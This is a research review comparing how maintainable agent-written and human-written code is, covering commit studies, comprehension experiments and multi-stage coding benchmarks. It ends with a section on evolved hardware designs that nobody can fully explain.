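The researchers took their sample from AIDev, a dataset that identifies which coding agent worked on a pull request. It covers 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects, 1,470 from agents and 1,332 from people, which together added 854,139 lines. The pull requests date from before August 2025, and the researchers followed the added lines until the end of that year, so they could observe each line for at least five months.

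In the study, people made 85.7% of the commits that modified code by Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks. They made 88.6% of the commits that modified code by agents that developers supervise more closely, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and 96.9% of those that modified code written by people.

The share varies with what one counts and for how long. This table gives the share of modifications that agents made:

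| Unit counted | Time since the merge | Supervised agents' code | Devin's code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commits | 7 days | 14.5% | 24.6% |
| Commits | 30 days | 12.3% | 22.5% |
| Commits | Whole period | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Modified lines | Whole period | 9.8% | 5.7% |
| Follow-up pull requests | 7 days | 15.6% | 29.9% |
| Follow-up pull requests | 30 days | 13.3% | 25.5% |
| Follow-up pull requests | Whole period | 11.8% | 13.7% |

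The time window matters most for Devin because it tends to return to its own code quickly, after a median of 2.8 days, compared with 42 days for Copilot. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 of Devin's changes to its own code and judged that 14 were part of the original pull request's work. A one-week count therefore includes many changes that finish earlier work, while a longer count includes more of what people usually mean by maintenance. The result also depends on whether commits or lines are counted. Over the whole period, agents made 14.3% of the commits that modified Devin's code but only 5.7% of the line changes, so their commits must have changed fewer lines on average than people's.

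These choices help explain why earlier studies seem to disagree. Rahman and colleagues cite one study in which people did about 83% of the maintenance of agent-created files, and another in which the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes. The first study counted every later commit to a file over six months, while the second counted only confirmed fixes within 30 days. An agent's share of fixes can be very different from its share of all later work. Under every unit and window that Rahman and colleagues tried, people made most of the changes.

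This is good evidence that open-source developers were still maintaining agent-written code in 2025, but weaker evidence that they understood it. Among the changes that edited a line without deleting it, 18.8% altered only spaces and similar formatting. In one project, a single commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, which a person can do without knowing what the lines are for. About three quarters of the agents' lines had not changed by the end of 2025, and the data don't show whether anyone had read them. Those agents were also less capable than the ones that now write most of the code at Google and Anthropic.

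The count also depends on whose name is on a commit. Some commits by people name a coding agent as co-author, and if these count as the agent's work, the human share falls from 87.7% to 83.7%. Many developers may not credit the agent, and if a developer who gives every bug to the AI commits the fixes under their own name, those fixes count as human maintenance.

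## Can people understand and extend AI-written code?

Commit records can't show whether people understand the code they change, but researchers can test this in experiments by asking people questions about the code or timing them while they change it. Developers who took over a small feature from a stranger extended it about as fast whether or not the stranger had used AI. But people who had an AI write their code knew it less well than people who wrote their own. These results are compatible because everyone in the first comparison was new to the code, whereas in the second some people had written it themselves.

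### Taking over a stranger's code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether developers can extend code that someone else wrote with AI. Its 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, worked on a Java web application. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature, 39 with AI assistance and 37 without. In the second phase, the other 75 each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. If AI-assisted code were harder to maintain, the participants who received it should have taken longer than the rest or left the code in a worse state.

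The median newcomer took 136 minutes to extend an AI-assisted solution and 173 minutes to extend an unassisted one. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI-assisted code might be much easier to extend or about a fifth slower. The finished code did not differ significantly on CodeHealth either. This is a rating from 1 to 10 that deducts points for patterns that make code hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. (CodeScene, where Borg works, supplies the rating.)

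The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. The plan registered beforehand, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2024), predicted that AI would help and set a target of 64 newcomers per group, which would have given an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With the actual groups of 40 and 35, the chance was about 57%, and only 17% for a small effect. The researchers also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting assumption. From a neutral assumption, it gave a 76% probability that newcomers work faster on code that a habitual AI user wrote with AI. The probability was below 40% from a pessimistic assumption.

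Many people also dropped out, and only 75 of the 225 assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution. If people had given up on the worst code, the recorded times would make that code look easier than it was. There is little sign that this favoured either group, since newcomers completed about one extension per original solution in both. The times are rough, because about half of all participants took breaks and most of those had to estimate how long they had worked.

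A bigger limitation is that AI had written little of the code. Participants with AI added a median of 123 lines to an existing application, and those without it added 166. They worked in late 2024 and early 2025, mostly with GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. None handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, so a developer was involved throughout and could reject or rewrite whatever looked wrong. Only the second phase was a randomised trial. In the first, the participants who used AI had said beforehand that they liked working that way, and more of them were beginners in Java.

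Four of the participants with AI worked more like people who use coding agents today, adding more than 2,000 lines each. One of them added 10,788, though about 90% of these were comments, tests and a large styling library. Two of the four received some of the highest CodeHealth scores in the first phase. But CodeHealth is an average over files, so a solution doesn't lose points just for being long, even though a newcomer would have more code to read.

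### Knowing code that an AI wrote for you

Newcomers never have the knowledge that comes from writing the code, so researchers have to test people on their own work to measure what they lose when an AI writes it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig did this with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026).

Each participant was given three small programming problems. They solved one by hand and one with a chat model, and only read the description of the other. The problems were to remove the line break at the end of a text, convert percentages to grades, and calculate invoices for different types of customer. The researchers varied which problem each participant solved by hand, solved with the model, or only read. They didn't tell participants beforehand that their understanding would be tested, so that nobody would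 study the code more closely than usual.

The researchers then planted faults that changed what the program did but still let it run, and asked participants to find them. For example, if a method gives the top grade from 90% upwards, changing 90 to 91 gives a student with exactly 90% the wrong grade. For the third problem, participants looked for faults in a solution they had never seen.

| Code | Faults found | Estimated time per fault |
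| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Generated by the participant with the chat model | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Unseen | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Participants did best on code they had written themselves, but their results on generated code were much closer to those on their own code than to those on unseen code. They found about 13 percentage points more of the faults in generated code than in unseen code, and took less than half as long over each. This counts against the strongest reading of Naur's argument, that nobody understands generated code even when it is new. Somebody who describes a problem to a model, tries the answer and corrects it learns quite a lot about the code, at least when it is a single method.

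Participants also still had plenty to do when they used the model. The researchers ran a version of Qwen3-32B on their own hardware with its reasoning mode switched off. When they gave it only the description of the grading problem, its first attempt failed all ten times. Participants who needed to work out why a solution failed had to look at it. A current agent would probably solve all three problems on the first attempt, so its users would have less reason to read the code.

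Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested an agent that edits files directly. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. Half the students had the agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and proposed changes for them to accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write the program themselves or adapt the examples.

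The students who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the 15 rules the researchers used to score the game. All the students then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, and the only code they could see was the short extracts included in some questions.

| Question | Agent users | Chatbot users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent extracts is yours? | 59% | 96% |
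| What is this part of the code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74% | 75% |

Averaged over the four types of question, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. The gap was widest on recognising their own code, where agent users did little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The average overstates the problem for maintenance, because recognising an extract mainly tests memory. The two extracts do the same thing, so somebody could understand the program perfectly and still not remember which version it contains. Predicting what a change would do is much closer to a maintainer's job, and the groups scored almost the same on those questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users understood how the website behaved but not the code behind it. The 23-point gap on questions about what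 a part of the program is for is stronger evidence of a loss that matters, because a maintainer who doesn't know a function's purpose can't easily tell whether it is safe to change.

The questions might also have been harder for one group, because a language model wrote them separately for each student's code. The researchers compared samples from both groups and found no clear difference in difficulty. They also checked whether chatbot users scored higher only because their unfinished games led to simpler questions. This is unlikely, because students' scores on the first task barely predicted their comprehension scores.

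### Better code, weaker understanding

After the questions, every student had 20 minutes to extend their own game using only the restricted chatbot. They had to let players win by occupying all four corners, colour the two players' symbols, and add a reset button. Only 16% said they had expected to have to change their code.

The agent users knew less about the code they were extending, but their scores were similar to the chatbot users' and slightly higher. Balepur and colleagues' explanation is that the agent users started from a more complete and correct game, which was easier to extend, and that this roughly offset their weaker understanding.

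The researchers estimated the size of each effect with a statistical model, expressed as a share of the 12 rules for the extension:

0.177 (better starting code) − 0.204 (weaker comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038

Starting with better code gained an agent user about two rules, while weaker comprehension lost them slightly more than two. The overall advantage of 0.038 is about half a rule, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 rules worse to almost 3 rules better.

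The first term partly reflects how the researchers scored the extension. A game with no working way to place symbols, for instance, automatically failed the rules about colouring them. A chatbot user who had run out of time on the first task could therefore lose points however well they understood their code. The second term is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not randomly assign comprehension as they did the tools. Able students may simply have done better on both the questions and the extension. The researchers adjusted for this using a short web programming quiz that students took at the start, but it can't capture everything that makes someone good at the task.

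Chatbot users also had more relevant practice. They had already spent most of an hour writing code by hand with the same chatbot, while agent users had a five-minute warm-up. Some of the agent users' difficulty may therefore have come from an unfamiliar way of working, and that part would have shrunk with time.

For one small extension, using the agent did the students no measurable harm overall. It might do more harm over a series of changes, because a better first version helps once, while weak understanding could make every later change harder until people have learned the code by working on it. This is a guess, since nobody in the experiment made a second change.

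### Habits and code that went with better understanding

Agent users differed a lot in how much they understood. Most of their prompts copied a requirement from the task. The 25 students who did this averaged 65% on the comprehension questions. Nine students sometimes translated a requirement into technical terms, for example by naming the page element that should display a message, and they averaged 74%. Translating a requirement this way took some knowledge of how the program worked.

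Students who reviewed the agent's edits more carefully also scored higher. Six students sometimes sent their next prompt without reviewing the last edit, which accepted it automatically, and they averaged 62%. Seven accepted changes file by file and averaged 78%. The second group had also done better on the opening quiz, but the pattern held when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that. Even this group scored below the chatbot users' average of 84%, so reading an agent's edits did not teach students as much as writing the code.

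Oertel and colleagues also found that comprehension was significantly lower among participants who relied heavily on the chat model and engaged little with the task. They summarise an experiment by Qiao and colleagues in which 15 people worked on an existing codebase. GitHub Copilot improved their performance on the tasks but not their understanding of the codebase. Participants who frequently checked the results as they worked understood the codebase better.

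Asking the agent for an explanation did not guarantee understanding. The six of Balepur's students who asked it to explain the project averaged 64%, slightly below those who copied requirements. They may have asked because they were already confused, or read the explanation without testing themselves on it. With so few students, the low score may also be due to chance.

Students understood the agent's code better when the file with the game's logic was shorter and contained a smaller share of comments. This file averaged 125 lines for agent users and 83 for chatbot users, partly because the agent users' versions met more of the requirements. An agent's comments often just restate the code instead of giving the reasons for it. They can also help somebody make a change without understanding much else. One student said the comments made it easy to see where new features should go, but that not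 having fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand as a whole.

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that all of these comparisons are exploratory. The comparisons rest on 27 agent users who chose their own habits and often combined several. They give some reason to try shorter code and file-by-file review, but they don't show that a rule requiring either would improve understanding.

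Students also had a rough sense of how well they understood their code. Those who said they understood it tended to score higher on the questions, and the agent users as a group recognised that they understood less. They still preferred the agent because it was quick and took little effort. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." The developers who told Lyu and colleagues that they put off understanding their code were similarly aware of the trade-off.

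### Learning a skill and understanding an artifact

Understanding a particular program is different from being able to program, and AI could affect one without affecting the other. An experienced developer who lets an agent write a payment system may know little about that system but still have the skills to study it. A beginner may be able to explain their own small program after an hour with a chatbot but be unable to write the next one.

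In an experiment at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several operations at once. Participants built two features with Trio, either with or without AI, and then took a quiz on the library. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that InfoQ (2026) reports was not significant. They averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without AI, according to Osmani, and the gap was largest on debugging questions.

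Scores again varied widely with how people used the AI. Engineers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it generate the code scored below 40%. As in Balepur's experiment, the engineers chose how to use the AI, so the more motivated ones may have asked more questions and would have learned more anyway.

A smaller experiment with 21 participants by Alakmeh and colleagues, which Oertel and colleagues also summarise, found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. But participants who let the AI direct their work performed well only while they had it. They struggled to answer questions about the code and to apply what they had done to a new task.

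Developers' skills limit how fast they can learn a program they take over. In the toy model of a company's developers, U is the number of lines they understand and c is the rate at which they learn. Developers who know a codebase poorly start with a low U, which they can raise by studying. Weaker skills would lower c for every codebase they take over. Shen and Tamkin's result suggests that delegating work to AI could lower c for people who are new to a technology. Their experiment doesn't show that experienced developers lose skills they already have.

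### Which handovers the experiments resemble

The three main experiments come closest to a handover in which people have no AI at all.

| Experiment | Who worked on the code | Help available | Code involved | Closest handover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borg and colleagues | Strangers | No AI | A median of 123 added lines in an existing application | No AI |
| Balepur and colleagues | The people who had directed the agent | A chatbot that could not see the code | About 125 lines of game logic, plus the page's structure and styling | Between no AI and a weaker AI |
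| Oertel and colleagues | The people who had written or generated the code, and strangers | The task description | One method per problem | No AI |

None of these studies tests a handover in which people can use either an older model that can search the whole codebase or a competitor's best agent. Researchers could test both by repeating the second phase of Borg's study and giving newcomers different AI systems.

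The experiments also leave out much of what makes large systems hard to maintain. A newcomer can read 125 lines in under an hour, but people who take over a million lines first have to work out which parts matter, and a fault may come from how two distant parts interact. Participants worked from written requirements, so they did not have to recover a forgotten reason like the one for the 26-hour wait before payment. They also returned to their own code in the same session, before they had time to forget it.

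It isn't clear how a larger codebase would change the results. In a codebase of a million lines, most human developers don't know most of the code anyway, so having written a small part of it by hand helps them less. Borg's comparison, which is fairly reassuring, may then be more relevant. But his newcomers could not consult the author of either kind of code. At a real company, someone who takes over a colleague's code can often ask that colleague about it, which Naur thought was the main way newcomers learn a program. The experiment therefore left out what may be the greatest advantage of human-written code.

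Each piece of code in Borg's experiment was also handed from one developer to another only once. A company's codebase goes through thousands of changes, and small differences in quality could accumulate, especially when agents build on code that other agents wrote.

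## Does code become harder to change as agents build on agents' work?

Agents succeed somewhat less often when they change code that an agent wrote than when they change code that a person wrote for the same job. In two experiments, their success rate was between five and six percentage points lower on average. Programs that agents extend repeatedly also become longer and more tangled. But in popular open-source projects, most agents' code needed no more follow-up work than people's code in its first 90 days. Nobody has yet compared how well people build on the two kinds of code over a series of changes.

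### How small faults compound

An agent that starts a new session has often read only part of the codebase it is about to change. Suppose the company with the 26-hour wait before payments asks an agent to handle refunds, which must wait equally long after approval. The agent never opens the file that contains the existing rule, so it writes its own:

```python
# refunds.py, added by the agent
import time

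def can_refund(refund):
    try:
        return time.time() - refund["approved"] >= 93600
    except KeyError:
        return True
```

This works, since 93,600 seconds are 26 hours. But the program now contains the same rule twice, in two styles. The payment code uses dates and a constant named `HOLD`, while the refund code uses seconds and a bare number. The error handling has no effect as long as every refund has an approval time. If a refund lacks one, the program pays it out even though nobody approved it, when it should have stopped.

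A manager later extends the wait to 48 hours. An agent that searches the code for `HOLD` or for 26 finds only the payment rule and changes it. The refund tests still pass because they expect 26 hours, and refunds go out early. The next agent that needs a waiting rule finds two styles and may imitate either. The risk of missing a copy also grows with the number of copies. If an agent has a 90% chance of finding each of five copies, independently of the others, it has only a 59% chance of finding them all (0.9⁵).

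People make all of these mistakes too, so a company that delegates coding to agents needs to know whether the code they leave behind is harder to build on than code written by people.

### One task, two first authors

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a framework named CodeThread. They started from benchmarks of real programming tasks. Each task has a codebase from some point in a project's history, a description of a bug or missing feature, the developers' own solution, and tests that check whether a solution works.

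The researchers turned each task into two. First they deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, leaving only their names and inputs, and had an agent rewrite them from a description. They kept the result only if it passed every test of existing behaviour and did not already solve the original task. This gave them two working versions of the codebase, one with the developers' functions and one with the agent's. The same agent then attempted the original task in both versions. Since the agent attempting the task and the tests were the same, a difference in success should come from who wrote the functions.

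The 1,377 tasks came from four benchmarks and covered 78 projects in ten programming languages. Four models took part, and the main comparison uses only the tasks on which all four had produced an acceptable first version. There were 406 of these, and the published percentages imply these totals:

| Model | Solved on human code | Solved on its own code | Largest drop on any one benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
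| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 216 (53%) | 191 (47%) | 7.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 187 (46%) | 187 (46%) | 12.5 points |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 (52%) | 173 (43%) | 13.1 points |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 (53%) | 192 (47%) | 6.9 points |

Human code was the better starting point in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-5 did slightly better on its own code on two benchmarks and Claude did on one, while MiniMax tied on one. One benchmark had only 16 tasks, so Claude's 6.2-point gain there is a single task and GPT-5's 12.5-point loss is two. GLM's 13.1-point drop is much more reliable because it comes from the largest benchmark, where many changes span several files. The average gap was widest, at 8.2 points, for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and narrowest, at 4.1 points, for bug fixes.

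Across all the tasks, including those that only some models shared, an agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other in 454 cases. In 64.3% of these, it succeeded on the human code. Patel and colleagues ran each combination only once, and agents don't always repeat their successes, so some of the 454 cases are due to luck. But luck should favour both versions about equally, so it would be unlikely to produce a split of roughly 292 to 162.

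### What went wrong on the agents' code

Patel and colleagues tested whether agents' code is harder to change because it is more complicated. They compared the two first versions on four standard measures of complexity and length, such as the number of paths through a function and the number of statements. Differences on these measures did not predict which version would succeed.

The clearest signal in the code was whether the agent had changed how a function checks its inputs or handles errors. When it had, the odds that human code would win were 1.83 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). In one C program, the developers' function for moving a slot in a cluster returned zero if the move failed, so the calling code could detect the failure. The agent's function printed the error and carried on if the error message contained certain words. In a TypeScript program, the agent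 gave an option a "disabled" property that was not in the original, so clicking the option no longer opened a dialog box. In the second step the agent added another option with the same property, and all nine tests of the new feature failed.

This accounts for only part of the gap. The researchers had a language model examine 262 cases where the agent's first version behaved differently from the human one and the second edit succeeded only on the human code. The model traced the failing test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%), and most of the others failed for unidentified reasons. Human code also led to better results more often when the agent's second edit was longer on its own code than on the human code, but the extra length may be a result of the difficulty rather than its cause.

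Human code also had some advantages that have little to do with quality. The developers wrote the tests for a codebase that contained their own functions, so an agent's function could fail a test because it differed from the original in a way that no description mentioned. This disadvantage is partly realistic, because the rest of a real codebase also relies on behaviour that nobody wrote down. And since the projects are public, the models may have seen the original code and its fix during training.

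A second experiment found a loss of similar size. Pan and Zhang (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, reconstructed 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Building on its own earlier changes lowered an agent's success in all ten combinations of coding system and model, by 5.6 points on average. They attribute this mainly to earlier tests that the inherited code already failed, and much less to code that was harder to work with. CodeThread excluded first versions that failed existing tests, so this can't explain its results. Still, both experiments suggest that agents lose more from behaviour that an earlier agent broke or altered than from complicated structure. People who take over such code can repair broken behaviour once they find it, but no test that existed at the time caught the altered behaviours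 in CodeThread.

### Extending the same program up to seven times

Two or three steps may be too few for decay to show. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has 36 problems of three to eight stages each, 196 stages in all. An agent starts with an empty folder and chooses its own design, which it has to build on in later stages. Each stage is a new session, with only the code carried over. One problem asks for a tool that searches Python files, then also JavaScript and C++ files, and later searches by the structure of the code. An agent that scatters Python-specific rules through the program at the first stage has a lot to rewrite at the second.

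The researchers scored the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match known patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. To calculate it, they gave each function a mass of

C × √L

where C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its length in lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with C above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

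In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to one problem, for example, the `main` function grew over eight stages from 38 lines to 240 and from 13 paths to 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used a standard library to read command-line options. The last version read them in a hand-written loop that repeated the same pair of branches for seven options instead of using a shared function.

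Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions rose from 3.6 at the first stage to 23.7 at the last, and the cost of a stage more than doubled. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at only 14.8% of stages, counting tests from earlier stages, and no model completed a whole problem.

The erosion may not have caused the failures. Later stages may have been harder, and no agents attempted them on well-built code for comparison. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with passing the next stage (−0.02) and only a weak one with its cost (0.17). The number of lines of code predicted cost much better (0.50). In CodeThread, complexity measures were also poor predictors of whether an agent would succeed.

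Orlanski and colleagues also scored 473 Python projects on GitHub. Erosion averaged 0.68 in agent code and 0.34 in those projects, while verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Erosion rose over the history of 53% of the projects, so people's code was nearly as likely to improve as to get worse. The comparison favours the projects somewhat, because many are mature and a single commit often changes much less than a benchmark stage, which adds a whole feature.

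Telling models to write cleaner code helped at the start. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid wasteful and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages it passed also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. With most models, the code still got worse from stage to stage at about the same rate as without the instructions.

### Two studies of real projects

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, looked for decay in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They dated each adoption by the project's first Cursor configuration file. They compared changes in these projects with changes over the same months in 1,380 similar projects that had no such file.

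| Measure | Average change after adoption | How long it lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines added per month | +29% | Three to five times the usual number in the first month, with no gain left after two months |
| Commits per month | +3%, not significant | No clear effect |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | Persistent |
| Complexity of the code | +42% | Persistent |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7%, not significant | No clear effect |

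In a further analysis, projects that accumulated warnings and complexity later added fewer lines of code. He, Miller and colleagues conclude that a burst of fast work leaves behind problems that slow later work. Their data fit this explanation, but a configuration file shows only that somebody tried Cursor. The burst would also fade if developers tried it on one feature and then lost interest. The rise in complexity is harder to dismiss, since the estimates adjust for the size of the codebase.

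*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), a later comparison of five agents, found much less to worry about. The study examined 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. One outcome was how often developers reverted, or undid, a change.

| Author | Reverted within 90 days |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
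| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people, in opposite directions. On some other measures, agents also differed more from each other than from people. About 0.5% of Codex's pull requests appeared to contain a password or similar secret, compared with 3.3% of Claude Code's and 2.2% of people's. None of the five agents needed more follow-up commits per changed line than people did. But this measure favors agents that make large changes, because Kraishan counted later commits to one file and divided them by the size of the whole pull request. Claude Code, which scored best on this measure, had a median pull request of 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

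Developers decide which tasks to give an agent, and may choose the well-defined ones. They also decide which changes to merge. The low revert rates therefore cover only work that people selected and accepted, in popular projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. Ninety days is also a short time for duplicated rules to cause trouble.

The results here also depend on the choice of measure. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses of how long merged lines lasted. Lines from supervised agents tended to stay unmodified longer than people's lines. Devin's lines seemed to change sooner in 15 of the 22 analyses that treated every line as independent, but in only 3 of the 22 that allowed for lines in one project changing together. It is also unclear whether a long-lived line is a good sign, since developers may leave code alone because it works or because they are afraid to touch it.

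### Do stronger models remove the problem?

The agents in these studies of real projects are at least a year old. The newest evidence comes from Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *SlopCode Bench*, a benchmark the company helps fund. "Effort" is a setting for how much a model reasons before and during its work.

| Model | Effort | Stages passed in full | Erosion | Verbosity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
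| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
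| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Newer models write code that is much less redundant. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra scores below the 0.19 average that Orlanski and colleagues measured in human projects. Erosion has not fallen in the same way. Astra's is higher than GPT-5.5's at either setting, and every model in the table is still well above the human average of 0.34. Astra also passed only three more of the 196 stages in full than GPT-5.5 did.

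Reasoning effort made about as much difference to erosion as a new model generation did. When Opus 5.5 reasoned more, its erosion score fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the cost of a stage rose from $0.99 to $4.17, and it passed slightly fewer stages. A company that uses the cheaper setting may therefore get code as tangled as a model from the previous year would have written. These scores are averages over all stages, so they don't show whether the newer models' code decays more slowly or just starts out cleaner. CodeThread's results don't show this either, because its Claude and GPT models are older than any in the table.

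### People who build on agents' code

A handover depends on how well people can change agents' code, which CodeThread did not test. Patel and colleagues note that testing this would have required many developers. Each model in their experiment also built on its own code, which resembles continued delegation more than a handover to a competitor's model. A different model might work poorly with the first model's coding patterns, or it might detect mistakes that the first model tends to repeat.

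Results for agents could overstate or understate how hard code is for people to change. A model can read a 240-line function in seconds, so complexity might matter much less to an agent than to a person, who has to keep all the branches in mind. But a person who sees a function carry on after a failed operation may ask why, when an agent might not. In Borg's study, newcomers to the code extended AI-assisted code about as fast as other code, but developers had supervised all of the AI-assisted code.

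The missing experiment with human developers would take thousands of hours. If people solved about half the tasks and lost about six percentage points on agent code, as Claude and MiniMax did, researchers would need roughly 1,100 attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two hours an attempt, that is 4,400 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Timing the developers as well as scoring them would provide more information from each attempt, and a few dozen people could at least show whether the loss is much larger for people than for agents.

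## What happens when nobody can explain an engineering design?

Engineers can build, test and replace a physical part that nobody can explain, as long as they know exactly what it has to do. Repairing the part or adapting it to a new purpose is harder, and often means running the design software again. Software maintainers, by contrast, mostly edit the existing code, which engineers can't do with a part like an antenna already in orbit.

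### How a computer arrives at a strange design

Radio engineers traditionally start from a template, such as a familiar arrangement of transmission lines and coils, and adjust its dimensions until it performs well enough. In a talk abstract for IEEE IMS (2026), a microwave engineering conference, the speaker saw no reason to believe that this method produces the best design.

The alternative, inverse design, starts from the requirements. A program proposes a shape, a simulator calculates how it would behave, and a formula turns the result into a score. The program then varies the shapes that scored best and repeats the process many times. The formula may reward a strong signal or a small size, but it doesn't reward resemblance to a textbook design unless somebody adds a term for that.

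Most possible shapes don't resemble a familiar design. If an engineer divides a small square of metal into a 16-by-16 grid of pixels, and a design program can fill each pixel or leave it empty, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible layouts, or about 10⁷⁷. An accurate simulator is too slow to test more than a tiny fraction of them, so researchers often train a neural network on simulated examples and use its much faster predictions during the search.

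*Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) is one example. The researchers needed a metal structure to combine signals inside a power amplifier. They trained a neural network to predict how a pixel layout for the structure would pass and reflect signals at different frequencies. They then used a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates candidate designs, to search for layouts that suited two of the amplifier's operating states. They built two amplifiers this way and reported excellent measured performance from both.

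### A circuit that relied on unconnected cells

A much older experiment ran its search on a real chip instead of a simulator. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a working circuit that Thompson could only partly explain. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections a user can set by loading a file. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

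The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the tones, but the circuit had none. Each cell reacted within a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones.

Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. His program loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone and added up the output voltage during each burst. It then calculated a score:

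fitness = |k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings)| / 10

The constants k₁ and k₂ correct for small quirks in the measuring equipment. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 by copying or recombining strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each.

The best circuit in the first generation ignored its input. By generation 220 the best one mostly copied its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100 Thompson could see no errors. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

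He then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every path to the output, which appeared to rule out about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program froze cells at constant values, one after another, and left each one frozen if the circuit still worked. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of them had no connected path to the output. Yet freezing one of these severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

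Human engineers prevent such interactions. As Thompson explains, they break a system into parts that they can understand separately, restrict how those parts interact, and repeat this at each level. His algorithm had no such restrictions, so it could use any physical effect that raised the score.

This also tied the circuit to the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range it had been exposed to during the experiment, but made mistakes at 23.5°C and at 43°C. Thompson worried that it might fail on other chips of the same model, because nominally identical chips differ slightly in their delays and capacitances. Retellings often say that it did, but the test in his paper used a different part of the same chip. The best circuit's score fell by about 7% there. Another circuit from the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations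 restored perfect performance. Since the best circuit lost 7% between two supposedly identical areas of one chip, it would probably have transferred unreliably to other chips.

### An odd antenna that NASA could test

Evolved designs can also be robust enough to use in space. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) describes antennas, shaped rather like bent paper clips, for three satellites that NASA launched in March 2006.

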